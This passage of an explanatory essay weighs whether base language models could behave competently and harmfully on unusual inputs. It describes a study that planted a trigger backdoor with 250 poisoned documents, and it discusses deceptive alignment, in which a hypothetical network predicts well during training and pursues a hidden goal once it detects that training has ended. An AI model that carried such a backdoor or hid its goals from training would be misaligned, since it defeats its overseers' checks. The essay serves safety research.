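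Predictions can also affect the events they describe. In another example from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, investors ask a model for a stock's price a year from now. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. A network could therefore become more accurate by choosing text for its effects, making predictions that come true because people believe them. A base model's predictions never influenced the text it trained on, so training gave it no incentive either to consider such effects or to ignore them.

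### Tests on base models

It is hard to find direct tests of whether base models infer an AI author, or write working artefacts that go beyond their training data. The most relevant recent work uses models trained only on old text. Everything that happened later is new to these models but known to researchers, who can use it to check the models' answers.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a base model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how well the model predicted a short description of each event together with its year. They calculated the prediction loss on each passage in bits and divided it by the passage's length in bytes.

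Models trained on historical text predicted events from after their cutoff less well than events from before it. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model that had presumably read about most of the events, did about equally well on all periods. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models of Polish from before 1918, reviews studies that also found that language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making the models larger doesn't fix this by itself.

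These results count against the idea that a larger predictor will be able to predict the future, but they are weak evidence about whether it could invent something new. Most of the twentieth century would have surprised even an excellent forecaster in 1913, and later events often involve words that didn't exist yet. A new piece of malicious code, by contrast, might need only an unfamiliar combination of known techniques. TypewriterLM is also not very capable. It answered 43% of a standard set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a modern base model with little more than half as many weights. The models that have gone beyond human work by 2026 don't settle whether prediction alone can lead to invention either, because they received further training on results.

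A better test would give a model with a 1913 training cutoff the opening of a paper about a discovery from the 1920s and check whether the continuation works. Researchers would first have to make sure that the corpus didn't contain the answer, which is hard. Luo and colleagues, for example, mention a 13-billion-weight model with a 1930 cutoff that correctly named the US president of 1936.

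## Inputs unlike anything in the training text

An unusual input is one that is very improbable under the training distribution, such as a prompt that changes language at every word, or a page of the model's own writing after it has drifted away from human text. The opening of a physics paper dated 2060 is much less unusual, because the training text contains many similar physics papers. The prediction loss provides no gradient on inputs that never occur in training, so something else has to determine the model's output on them.

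### Two rules for a diary

Suppose a corpus consists entirely of diaries from 1901 to 2020, with a date at the top of every page and no days missed. After the page for 28 February, the network has to predict the next date. It could learn the rule that 29 February comes next if the year is divisible by 4, and 1 March otherwise. Or it could learn the calendar's actual rule, which is the same except that a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

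| Year | Divisible-by-4 rule | Calendar rule | In the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1 March | 1 March | Yes |
| 2000 | 29 February | 29 February | Yes |
| 2020 | 29 February | 29 February | Yes |
| 2100 | 29 February | 1 March | No |

Two networks that follow these rules have exactly the same loss, and their losses would still match on more diaries from the same years. The real web contains explanations of leap years, so a real model may well know the calendar rule. But there are presumably many other regularities that nobody has written down.

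A third rule follows the calendar until the end of 2020 and fills every later diary with threats. It also fits the corpus perfectly. Hardly anyone would expect a network to learn this rule, but the loss can't explain why, because it is the same for all three rules. The explanation must lie in the network's architecture (how its layers are arranged and connected) and in gradient descent, which together make some rules easier to learn than others. Researchers call these tendencies inductive biases.

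A bias towards simple rules would make the network less likely to learn the third rule. The network would need extra machinery to recognise late dates and switch to threats, and nothing in these diaries would lead gradient descent to build it. However, the same bias favours the divisible-by-4 rule over the correct one. The bias therefore gives some protection against elaborate harmful exceptions, but much less against simple rules that are wrong.

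It is not clear how far a bias towards simple rules can be trusted. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, an essay mostly sceptical about the dangers of larger versions of GPT-3, doubts that shorter rules are always closer to the truth. It also questions whether gradient descent reliably finds simple rules, but concedes that many papers suggest it tends towards solutions that generalise well.

### Different networks with the same score

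The statistician Leo Breiman trained many decision trees, a simple kind of predictive model, and found that they could be equally accurate on test data while working very differently inside. He called this the Rashomon effect. According to the same essay, neural networks behave similarly, since networks of the same design trained from different random starting weights often reach about the same loss but make different kinds of mistakes.

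A more recent name for the problem is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treated it as a threat to the credibility of the whole field in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to detect it by training several models to do about equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The more such models a researcher can find, the less the familiar data determines how a model should behave on unfamiliar data. The paper concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. It also warns that a model might do well on unfamiliar data by accident, so a good result there doesn't guarantee that the model is reliable.

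A network can fit its training data closely and still fail outside it. For example, a network trained on points from y = x², with x between −1 and 1, can fit those points closely, but many common designs continue in a straight line once x is far enough outside that range. The curve has a slope of 2 at x = 1, so a network that continued at that slope would give 19 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. Adding more points between −1 and 1 wouldn't fix this.

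### Simplicia and Doomimir

Zack Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) presents the disagreement about unfamiliar inputs as a play between Simplicia, a cautious optimist, and Doomimir, who thinks humanity is doomed.

Simplicia points out that training examples cover so few of the possible inputs that a network could, in principle, do anything on the rest. She finds it striking that networks behave so sensibly on those other inputs. Her main example is addition modulo 59, which works like a clock with 59 hours, so that 50 + 20 = 11. A small network trained on 80% of the 3,481 such problems learns to solve the remaining 20% too.

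This is more impressive than it may sound. About 696 problems remain, each with 59 possible answers, so the number of complete answer tables that agree with the training examples is

59⁶⁹⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹²³²

Only one of these tables is correct, so a network that picked one at random would almost never find it. In Davis's second dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), Simplicia explains that a network finds it by arranging the numbers around a circle and computing with angles, much as a person counts forward on a clock face. Because training doesn't pick rules at random, the number of bad rules that fit the data is a poor guide to how likely training is to find one.

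Language models also handle many requests unlike anything in their corpus. Somebody gave GPT-3 the opening of a news report in which the credit card company Visa invades Taiwan, and it wrote an impressive continuation. One commenter on the first dialogue mentioned that GPT-4 can write a rap battle between Donald Trump and Naruto, a cartoon ninja. These successes are good evidence for Simplicia's view, but each request combines familiar things, and requests that people enjoy making are probably not the strangest inputs.

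Doomimir is unimpressed by the arithmetic because he expects a network to solve a well-posed problem with one consistent solution, and he says "goodness" is not such a problem. On messier tasks, he expects the learned function to behave strangely on inputs that seem typical to the network but not to people. Simplicia answers that text and images are messy too, and that two programs that learned about English words from different datasets arrived at nearly the same pattern of relationships between the words.

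Gradient descent can fail even on a well-posed problem. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* describes an experiment with Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid turn on and off according to fixed rules. Springer and Kenyon built a network that could represent the rules exactly with the right weights. Training it on more than a million examples never produced those weights. Networks with many more weights than necessary did better.

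The two characters come closest to a shared example when they discuss a video game. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right edge of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent could go to the right edge anyway. Simplicia isn't surprised, because "go to the coin" and "go right" amounted to the same thing in training. She notes that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem.

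Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted this failure in advance. This is a serious problem for her, because developers will move the coin only if they realize its position matters. In the diary example, a developer who doesn't think to add a page about the year 2100 to the corpus will get whichever rule training happened to find. But Doomimir's question doesn't show that the unforeseen failures will be harmful.

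He has a separate reason to expect harm. He compares a language model to a captured alien actress, whose obedient lines reveal nothing about what she plans to do after the show. A commenter objected that this assumes a hidden agent for which there is no evidence. The loss doesn't require such an agent, and the commenter saw no sign of one emerging as models improved from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

### Useless failures and skilful ones

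A network can fail on an unusual input in two ways. In an incompetent failure, it produces useless output, such as one phrase repeated for a page. In competent harmful behaviour, it keeps its abilities but produces harmful output, such as well-written advice that would poison the reader. The game agent's failure was harmless, but it was competent because the agent still found its way through the level.

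Simplicia and Doomimir disagree about what endless repetition by base models shows. Doomimir says it illustrates that good results near the training data don't carry over to other inputs. Simplicia replies that the model's abilities failed along with its good behaviour, and that a simple program loop could have produced the same text. They are both right, but only Simplicia's point bears on danger. The model's abilities also fail when it gives garbled responses to barely trained tokens and when long samples grow incoherent. Most of the direct evidence about base models on strange inputs consists of failures of this kind.

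A plausible reason for the pattern is that a base model's abilities come from imitating human text, so when the imitation breaks down, the abilities should usually break down too. A game agent, by contrast, can learn how to move and where to go separately.

However, a network might misidentify only the kind of document it is continuing and still predict everything else well. If it continues a request for first aid as though it were the opening of a murder mystery, the result could be fluent, well-informed and harmful.

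Experiments on simpler networks give some support to Simplicia. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text classifiers on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to move towards a constant answer, often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common kinds of picture, that guess gives each kind a probability of about 10%. They found that unusual inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so fixed values in the network had more influence on the result.

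For a text predictor, the equivalent would be to give every token a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus. Sampled text would then be a jumble of common words such as "the" and "of", which would be a very incompetent failure. But Kang and colleagues didn't test text generators, and they say they can't yet specify exactly when the effect occurs. The effect did not always hold for inputs deliberately crafted to mislead a network.

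### Measuring whether failures are consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias² is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if its mistakes largely cancel out over many attempts.

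The models included Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, they made more incoherent errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This was true even among attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

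This seems to favour Simplicia, but consistency is not the same as incompetence. One version of the measure uses squared differences, so that a right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2. On a question with four options, it gives these results:

| What the model does | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
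| Guesses at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Is right 90% of the time, otherwise gives a random wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |
| Is right 90% of the time, otherwise always gives the same wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The last two rows have almost the same incoherence. Even if the wrong answer in the last row were skilful sabotage, the measure would still count most of the error as variance. It would therefore rate a model that does harm rarely but skilfully as incoherent.

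The study also provides little evidence about base models. All the language models tested had received further training in reasoning, and Hägele and colleagues argue that language models don't act as optimisers before reinforcement learning. Most of the test questions were also difficult rather than strange.

### Whether strange text could settle into a hostile pattern

One participant in an online discussion about future versions of GPT-3 suggested how a model might do competent harm without anyone requesting it. After an unusual prompt, the model's text might return to ordinary writing or stay outside the training distribution. If it stayed outside, it might settle into a pattern that keeps itself going like a virus, by getting the model to copy it before it drops out of the input. The participant feared that some of these patterns could be intelligent and malign, because a powerful model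 would already contain a detailed picture of the world and of how people think.

Some arithmetic shows why self-sustaining patterns could matter even if they rarely start. Suppose that at each token the model enters such a pattern with probability e, and once inside leaves it with probability l. In the long run, the share of text inside the pattern is

e / (e + l)

If e is one in a million and l is one in a thousand, the share is about 0.1%. If the pattern sustains itself so well that l is one in a billion, the share rises to 99.9%. But the model would still need about a million tokens, on average, to enter the pattern. A single document is normally much shorter than that, although a program that keeps feeding a model its own output could generate that many.

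Endless repetition is one self-sustaining pattern. A commenter on Davis's first dialogue described another, in systems that pass text through a chain of prompts. Some kinds of text tend to reproduce themselves from one prompt to the next, sometimes as a theme rather than word for word, and can take over the whole system. The commenter found that this often stops the system from doing its job.

These examples support the idea that text can get stuck in a pattern, but not that the pattern would be an intelligent one. A pattern persists if it makes its own continuation likely, and repeating a phrase does that very well without any intelligence. A hostile plan, by contrast, would have to stay coherent on inputs for which the network had little guidance from training.

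A more ordinary version of the conjecture is easier to believe. Strange text might drift back towards familiar writing and happen to become a story about a hostile machine. The network would then be competent again, because the text would resemble what it was trained on. It could write a good villain, with roughly the same abilities it uses for any other character.

### A behaviour planted with 250 documents

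The diary that turns to threats after 2020 is an invented example, but researchers have built real models with similarly narrow exceptions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many documents an attacker would have to add to a corpus to plant such an exception in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic researchers.

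The researchers trained base models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a rare trigger phrase and then gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

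A successful attack made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The researchers detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Text was noticeably worse when perplexity rose by 50. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both. This fits the way the prediction loss works, because clean documents that never contain the trigger don't directly correct the model's learned response to it.

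The researchers also planted a more orderly behaviour than gibberish. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and continued its training on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples. The model seldom switched after a similar phrase that was not the trigger. The trigger changed one choice but left the model's ability to write intact, a combination that competent harm would also require.

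The study therefore shows that a network can behave normally on almost every input and very differently on a few, and that ordinary tests could easily miss this. It does not show that networks develop such exceptions on their own. The trigger was rare, but it did occur in the corpus, and the model correctly learned what followed it. In the diary example, the network has no pages from after 2020 to learn from, so the planted documents provide only indirect evidence about inputs of that kind.

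Anthropic describes the planted behaviours as low-stakes, and notes that earlier work found it harder to plant vulnerable code or a way around a model's safeguards. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a behaviour in models much larger than 13 billion weights. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the corpus, which may be harder than writing them. When Souly and colleagues continued training the German-switching models on clean text alone, the trigger gradually became less reliable, and how quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples. They did not test whether behaviours planted in a base model would survive the further training that turns it into an assistant.

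## How gradient descent could produce a network with goals of its own

In the poisoning experiments, researchers planted the exception in the corpus, and gradient descent fitted the network to it. A network might also depart from ordinary text without any planted documents, if training happened to give it an objective of its own. An unusual input could then lead it to write competent, harmful text instead of gibberish, because it would still have all its abilities but would no longer use them only to predict text.

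*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, named this idea mesa-optimisation. Gradient descent searches for weights that lower the loss. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that itself searches for outputs that do well by some internal objective, which need not match the loss. The unfinished essay *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* recounts that Yudkowsky often makes a similar point about evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but the people it produced value sex for its own sake and invented condoms.

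### What the story requires

For a base model, five things would have to happen:

1. On some texts, an internal search lowers the loss.
2. The search comes to serve a lasting objective, which stays the same whatever the input.
3. This objective leads to ordinary predictions throughout training.
4. Gradient descent prefers this network to a plain predictor, or at least fails to turn it back into one.
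5. Somebody gives the finished model an input on which the objective favours harmful text.

The claim about search is the easiest to accept. Suppose a web page gives a railway timetable and then names the town where a passenger should change trains. A network that can't compare routes might give four towns a probability of 0.25 each, for a loss of 1.39 nats, while one that can might bring the loss close to zero. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post about what prediction training rewards, makes the same point about chess, where predicting a good move probably involves working out the opponent's replies. But if only one token in a million depends on such a search, the average loss falls by only about 1.4 millionths of a nat, so gradient descent will probably build the search only if it takes little of the network's capacity or helps with other texts too.

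A lasting objective is a much bigger step. In the timetable example, the target comes from the page, and on another page the same machinery might look for the cheapest route, or for the route a bank robber in a thriller would take. For the objective to last, the weights would have to contain a target, and the network would have to apply it when predicting recipes and obituaries as well as timetables.

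Predicting an agent is different from being one. A network that continues a politician's speech may need to compute what would win votes, but winning votes is the politician's goal. On the next page, the network may have to do the same for the politician's opponent. If gradient descent made the network plan toward the same goal on every page, the network would predict badly whenever a character wanted something else. The ability to plan might still make it easier for the network to develop a lasting goal of its own, because only the goal would be missing. But that goal would have to help with every text, and accurate prediction is the obvious candidate.

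### A network that aims to predict well

A network whose internal objective is to predict the next token accurately should write text as ordinary as any other predictor's. The danger comes if the objective also covers later tokens, because the network could then do better by making those tokens easier to predict. A mild case of this would be a network that writes dull text, but in the extreme version of this worry, the network tries to take over computers so that it can predict with more resources.

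Suppose that 90% of food blogs follow a recipe with an anecdote about the author's family, and the other 10% follow it with a standard copyright notice. The next word settles which of the two comes. Even a perfect predictor has a total loss of 30 nats on an anecdote, but it can predict the notice exactly. One network gives the two openings their true probabilities, while another steers towards the notice by reversing them:

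| Probabilities of anecdote and notice | Loss on next word, in training | Average loss on the rest, in training | Average loss on the rest, when the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 2.08 | 27 | 3 |

Steering works only when the model writes its own text. In training, the corpus already contains the rest of the page, so the network's prediction can't change it. The steering network has 1.76 nats of extra loss with no reduction in later loss to offset it, so gradient descent corrects it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this property consequence-blindness, because training doesn't account for any effect a prediction might have on later text.

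This is a good reply to the worry, but it is about what training rewards, and a trained network might have learned something else. For example, a network that steered only when it recognised its own writing would have no extra loss on a corpus of human text. The reply is also weaker when the corpus contains text by earlier models, since that text may be correlated with the network's own behaviour. According to the post, nobody knows how much this matters.

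Training rewards computing ahead, although it doesn't reward steering. At each position, a modern language model can use results it computed at earlier positions, through connections called attention. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the earlier computation to help with later tokens as well. After "The Eiffel Tower", for instance, a model starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is". If capacity is limited, the network may lose a little accuracy on the next token to gain more on later ones.

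A comment on the post uses Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, to show the difference. Suppose one part of a network must predict the tenth number, 55, and another part must then predict the eleventh, 89. The second part is too weak to work out 89 by itself, but it can add. The first part could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. In training, however, the second part reads the corpus, where the number is just 55, so the trick never helps and only increases the first part's loss. Training does reward any shared internal calculation that helps predict both numbers.

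The post also describes informal experiments at Conjecture that blocked gradients from passing back through attention, so that training no longer directly rewarded computing ahead. The researchers trained four normal networks and four modified ones, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. The change barely affected the smallest network but hurt larger ones more. The post gives no figures and warns against treating the results as strong evidence.

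### A network with an unrelated aim

Suppose the network's internal objective is unrelated to prediction, and it computes which outputs would lead to as many geese as possible. On its own, this objective would produce terrible predictions, so gradient descent would quickly change it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes how such an objective could survive through deceptive alignment. The network computes that if it predicts badly, training will change its weights and it will no longer promote geese. It therefore predicts well for as long as training continues.

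This requires much more than an internal search. The network's objective must concern what happens after the current training step, or protecting it from modification would do nothing to achieve it. The network must also have a rough model of what training rewards, and predict that the threat of modification will eventually end. A capable base model could learn about training from the many web pages that explain it, but that knowledge wouldn't give it a long-term objective.

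The network would have to recognise when training had ended. A date later than any in the corpus might be a clue, as might a page of its own writing. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports that larger models often become aware that they are generating text, because the text drifts away from human writing. Several commenters doubted this and asked for an experiment that others could repeat. One commenter said they had seen the same thing but weren't allowed to share the outputs.

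The text would also need to affect the world. If an airport asked the goose network for a bird-control plan, the network might write a professional-looking one that would attract geese to the runway. It would have much less opportunity to influence events if someone asked it for a limerick.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues consider several accounts of what a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, and a deceptive agent seeking power. They judge that prediction training is relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents, mainly because prediction is such a simple target. They aren't certain, and hope that methods for examining a network's internal workings can resolve the remaining doubt.

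### The cost of hidden reasoning

At every token, the goose network would have to represent its objective, recognise that it is in training, and conclude that it should predict well before making the prediction, while a plain predictor would only have to make the prediction. Suppose the extra reasoning takes up enough of the network to raise the average loss by 0.001 nats, about the penalty for putting a probability of 0.001 on text that never occurs. Gradient descent could then reduce the loss by using those weights for prediction instead.

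The network could avoid most of this overhead by using its objective only when an input suggests that training has ended. But then the objective would not affect the network's predictions during training, so it would receive no gradient from the loss. Gradient descent would neither remove nor maintain the part of the network that encodes it.

Weight decay, if the developers use it, would gradually erase a goal that doesn't improve the network's predictions. If each training step shrinks a weight by 0.003% and nothing restores it, about 5% of the weight is left after 100,000 steps. Weights that also help with prediction would not disappear this way, so a goal stored mostly in those might last. It would still be unclear how the goal formed if it never improved a prediction.

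The network also has few steps in which to plan. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the calculation for each token passes through each layer once. If one round of proposing and checking a plan takes eight layers, the network can complete at most 12 rounds per token. It can compare many options at once, but it can't improve one plan over many rounds.

*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk* doubts that gradient descent would build even a short search of this kind. A gene can act repeatedly during an animal's life, and a program can repeat a step by returning to the same line. A network of this type needs a separate copy of the step for each round, and one copy may be useless until the others are in place. The essay also disputes the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training might favour internal search because search has a short description.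 It argues that the description is short in a programming language but not in a network's weights.

The essay's author had abandoned the draft after finding a paper in which networks seemed to learn a form of gradient descent internally, but later decided that the paper's networks were too simplified, and its tasks too unusual, to refute the argument. Still, gradient descent can produce mechanisms whose parts depend on one another. Language models contain induction heads, for example, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help to copy whatever followed it. They typically rely on parts in two layers. So the argument shows that a long, intricate search is unlikely to develop, but not that a simple one is.

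A model can compute for longer when it writes, because each new token can build on the ones before. It could develop a long plan in the text, where a reader might see it. Outcome training can reward plans that rely on the model's own notes, but prediction training never does, because every token the model reads during that training comes from the corpus.

### Planning a rhyme

Some of the best evidence that language models plan comes from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model usually ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers broke the network's internal activity down into features, patterns that tend to respond to a recognisable idea. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break,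 before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

Work on other models has only partly confirmed this. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict the coming rhyme word from a network's internal activity. In three models, the probes worked best at the last word of the first line and at the line break, and much less well once the second line had begun. On general text, accuracy just fell steadily the further ahead the probes predicted. Smaller models had less information about the rhyme at the line break. However, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it.

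Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced the steps by which larger models complete a couplet and found less planning. The models began the second line with little information about how it would end. Towards the end of the line, features that detect this position became active and caused the network to attend to the end of the first line. This activated a feature for words with the required rhyme, such as "-ayed", which stayed active until the model produced a rhyme.

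*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a stress test on openly available models, found that the line break had no effect on the rhyme word for any of the pairs tried. This doesn't rule out a plan there, because the researchers looked for features that help to write a rhyme word and would have missed a plan stored in another form.

*What's the plan?* (2026) changed rhymes by steering the network, which means adding the average difference in internal activity between two sets of prompts while the model runs. The researchers found some planning for rhymes and for answers to questions even in their smallest models, though it was weaker there. It seems fairly clear that language models prepare for later words, but less clear how early they do so or whether they all do it the same way.

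This supports the claim that internal search or something like it can lower the loss, but it is weak evidence for a lasting objective, because the first line determines the rhyme sound and the model's target is gone once the couplet is finished. A human poet would also plan the rhyme, so planning it is part of predicting the poem. The experiments don't show that any model chooses words for their effect on readers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received further training after pretraining, so it wasn't a base model.

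Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), poems and nursery rhymes are common enough on the web for networks to develop separate features for particular sounds. The researchers found no comparable features for code or cooking, so they couldn't use their method there. They say that models may still plan in those areas in other ways. If so, researchers could easily miss plans that lack a simple sign such as a rhyme, and a hidden objective might be even harder to find.

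### Counting networks with hidden goals

According to the counting argument, gradient descent is likely to produce a network with a hidden goal, like the goose network, rather than a plain predictor. A capable network could do well in training as a means to geese, ducks or any number of other things. Far fewer goals involve valuing what training rewards for its own sake. The argument assumes that each kind of network that does well is about equally likely. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, discussed a version of it in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He gave the argument some weight but called his preferred version hazy.

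In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that, by the same reasoning, networks should never generalise. There are vastly more ways to fit the training data and fail on new examples than to fit it and succeed, as with the answer tables for addition modulo 59, yet networks often succeed. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting the possible outcomes gives no evidence about which one training will find. They also objected to treating a goal as a separate part of the network that could contain geese as easily as prediction.

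Hubinger answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. They counted functions, the complete tables of inputs and outputs, but training selects weights. Many settings of the weights can give the same function, and simple functions probably have more settings than complicated ones. Counting weight settings might therefore correctly predict that networks generalise, and could still suggest that hidden goals are likely.

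Nobody can carry out this count for a real network, but a simplified model shows what it would depend on. Suppose there are N possible hidden goals, and a network with any one of them needs k more bits to describe than a plain predictor. If each extra bit halves a network's probability, the odds of a hidden goal are

N × 2^(−k)

With 1,000 goals and no extra bits, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a hidden goal. With 10 extra bits they are about even, and with 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 against.

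Counting more possible goals doesn't make hidden goals much more likely, because each goal also takes bits to describe. There are about a million possible 20-bit descriptions, but each gets only about a millionth of the weight, so the two effects roughly cancel. Hidden goals are therefore likely in this model only if the machinery that leads from an arbitrary goal to good predictions takes very few more bits than whatever a plain predictor needs instead. This seems doubtful for a base model, since a plain predictor doesn't need to represent any goal at all.

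Belrose and Pope's example is that networks generalise well to new data from familiar sources. A deceptively aligned network would do that too, so this success isn't evidence against hidden goals. But they are right that just counting the possible networks of each kind gives no reason to expect a hidden goal, unless somebody can say how likely training is to find each kind.

### The universal prior

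The rule that each extra bit halves the probability comes from an ideal method of prediction called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. This was the theory behind the claim in the 2020 exchange that a predictor like GPT-3 could be catastrophic in the limit. It treats the data as a string of bits and considers every program that could have printed it. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and the probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that print it:

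P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ)

Suppose the data so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it, a 10-bit program that prints 0 next and a 14-bit program that prints 1. The shorter program has 2⁴ = 16 times the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. In reality infinitely many programs fit, but the short ones have most of the weight. Programs that predict wrongly drop out as more data arrives.

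The Solomonoff prior doesn't penalise a program for running slowly. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) uses a joke programming language to show how short programs can work in roundabout ways. In this language, the programmer must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, but it takes only 66 with a command that runs any quoted text as ordinary Python. The difference is much larger for longer programs, so the shortest version of nearly every program would use this command and bypass any safety feature that the joke language has and Python lacks.

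Christiano's 2016 worry about distant beings who broadcast a predictor's data involves a similarly indirect way of making good predictions. The shortest program that predicts well might simulate a universe with its own inhabitants. For example, a short program could simulate a simple universe, such as a huge grid in the Game of Life. With no limit on running time, it could run until intelligent life evolves. The program would also need a rule for turning the universe into bits, such as printing the state of one cell at regular intervals.

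The inhabitants might discover that their physics is simple, and conclude that their universe has some weight in the universal prior. If they cared about other universes, they could look for ones where somebody uses the prior to make an important decision. They would then predict that person's data and write it wherever a simple rule might read it. Xu imagines a program that simulates our own universe and, starting in 2100, checks every hour whether there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, printing 1 if there is and 0 if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron to or from the Moon.

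As long as the inhabitants predicted correctly, their program would keep its weight while others lost theirs. When the important decision came, they could send a false prediction that suited their aims. This change would not make the program longer, because the inhabitants would decide on it themselves.

Xu guesses that such a program might need only about 16 bytes, or 128 bits: up to 6 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for the printing rule. The figure for the starting pattern is very speculative, and Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, he thinks the data that singles out a particular decision-maker would contain at least a million bytes.

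The main rival is a program that simulates our universe and prints what the decision-maker's sensors record. This program must specify where in the universe the sensors are, which could take many bits. The inhabitants of the other universe can work out some of this themselves, because they care only about places where somebody makes decisions. Nobody knows whether their program or its rival is shorter, and a difference of 20 bits would give the shorter one about a million times the weight of the other.

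### Objections from computing limits

The inhabitants can't see which parts of their universe the program prints, and they get no feedback on their attempts to influence what it prints, so most of their signals would go unread. Defenders of the argument reply that the inhabitants could send signals in many places at once, and that a rule for reading a camera on Earth would be complicated too. Another objection is that inhabitants of different universes would want different things and cancel each other out. Xu replies that one especially simple universe might outweigh the rest, or that the inhabitants of each universe might try with only a 1% chance, so that they rarely interfered with each other.

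A harder problem is that no computer can calculate the universal prior, because no method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish. People inside a computable universe therefore can't simulate somebody who uses the prior exactly. They would have to reason about somebody using an approximation. Practical approximations stop running programs that take too long. If a universe takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps to evolve intelligent life and the predictor runs each program for only 10³⁰ steps, it stops long before that universe contains anyone who could manipulate its predictions.

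The prior also depends on the choice of programming language, as Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. The usual answer is that versions based on different languages come to agree as data accumulates. Because the prior can't be computed exactly, people usually propose approximating it. Neth argues that these two answers conflict, because computable approximations don't always come to agree.

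Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, started out sceptical and came to take the argument more seriously. He accepts that the universal prior ignores the fact that whoever is predicting must be running on some computer inside the universe. It therefore assigns too little probability to its data coming from a decision-maker's sensors, which favours the hypothesis that the data comes from another universe. But for the argument to work, that universe must also be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power and contain people who care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

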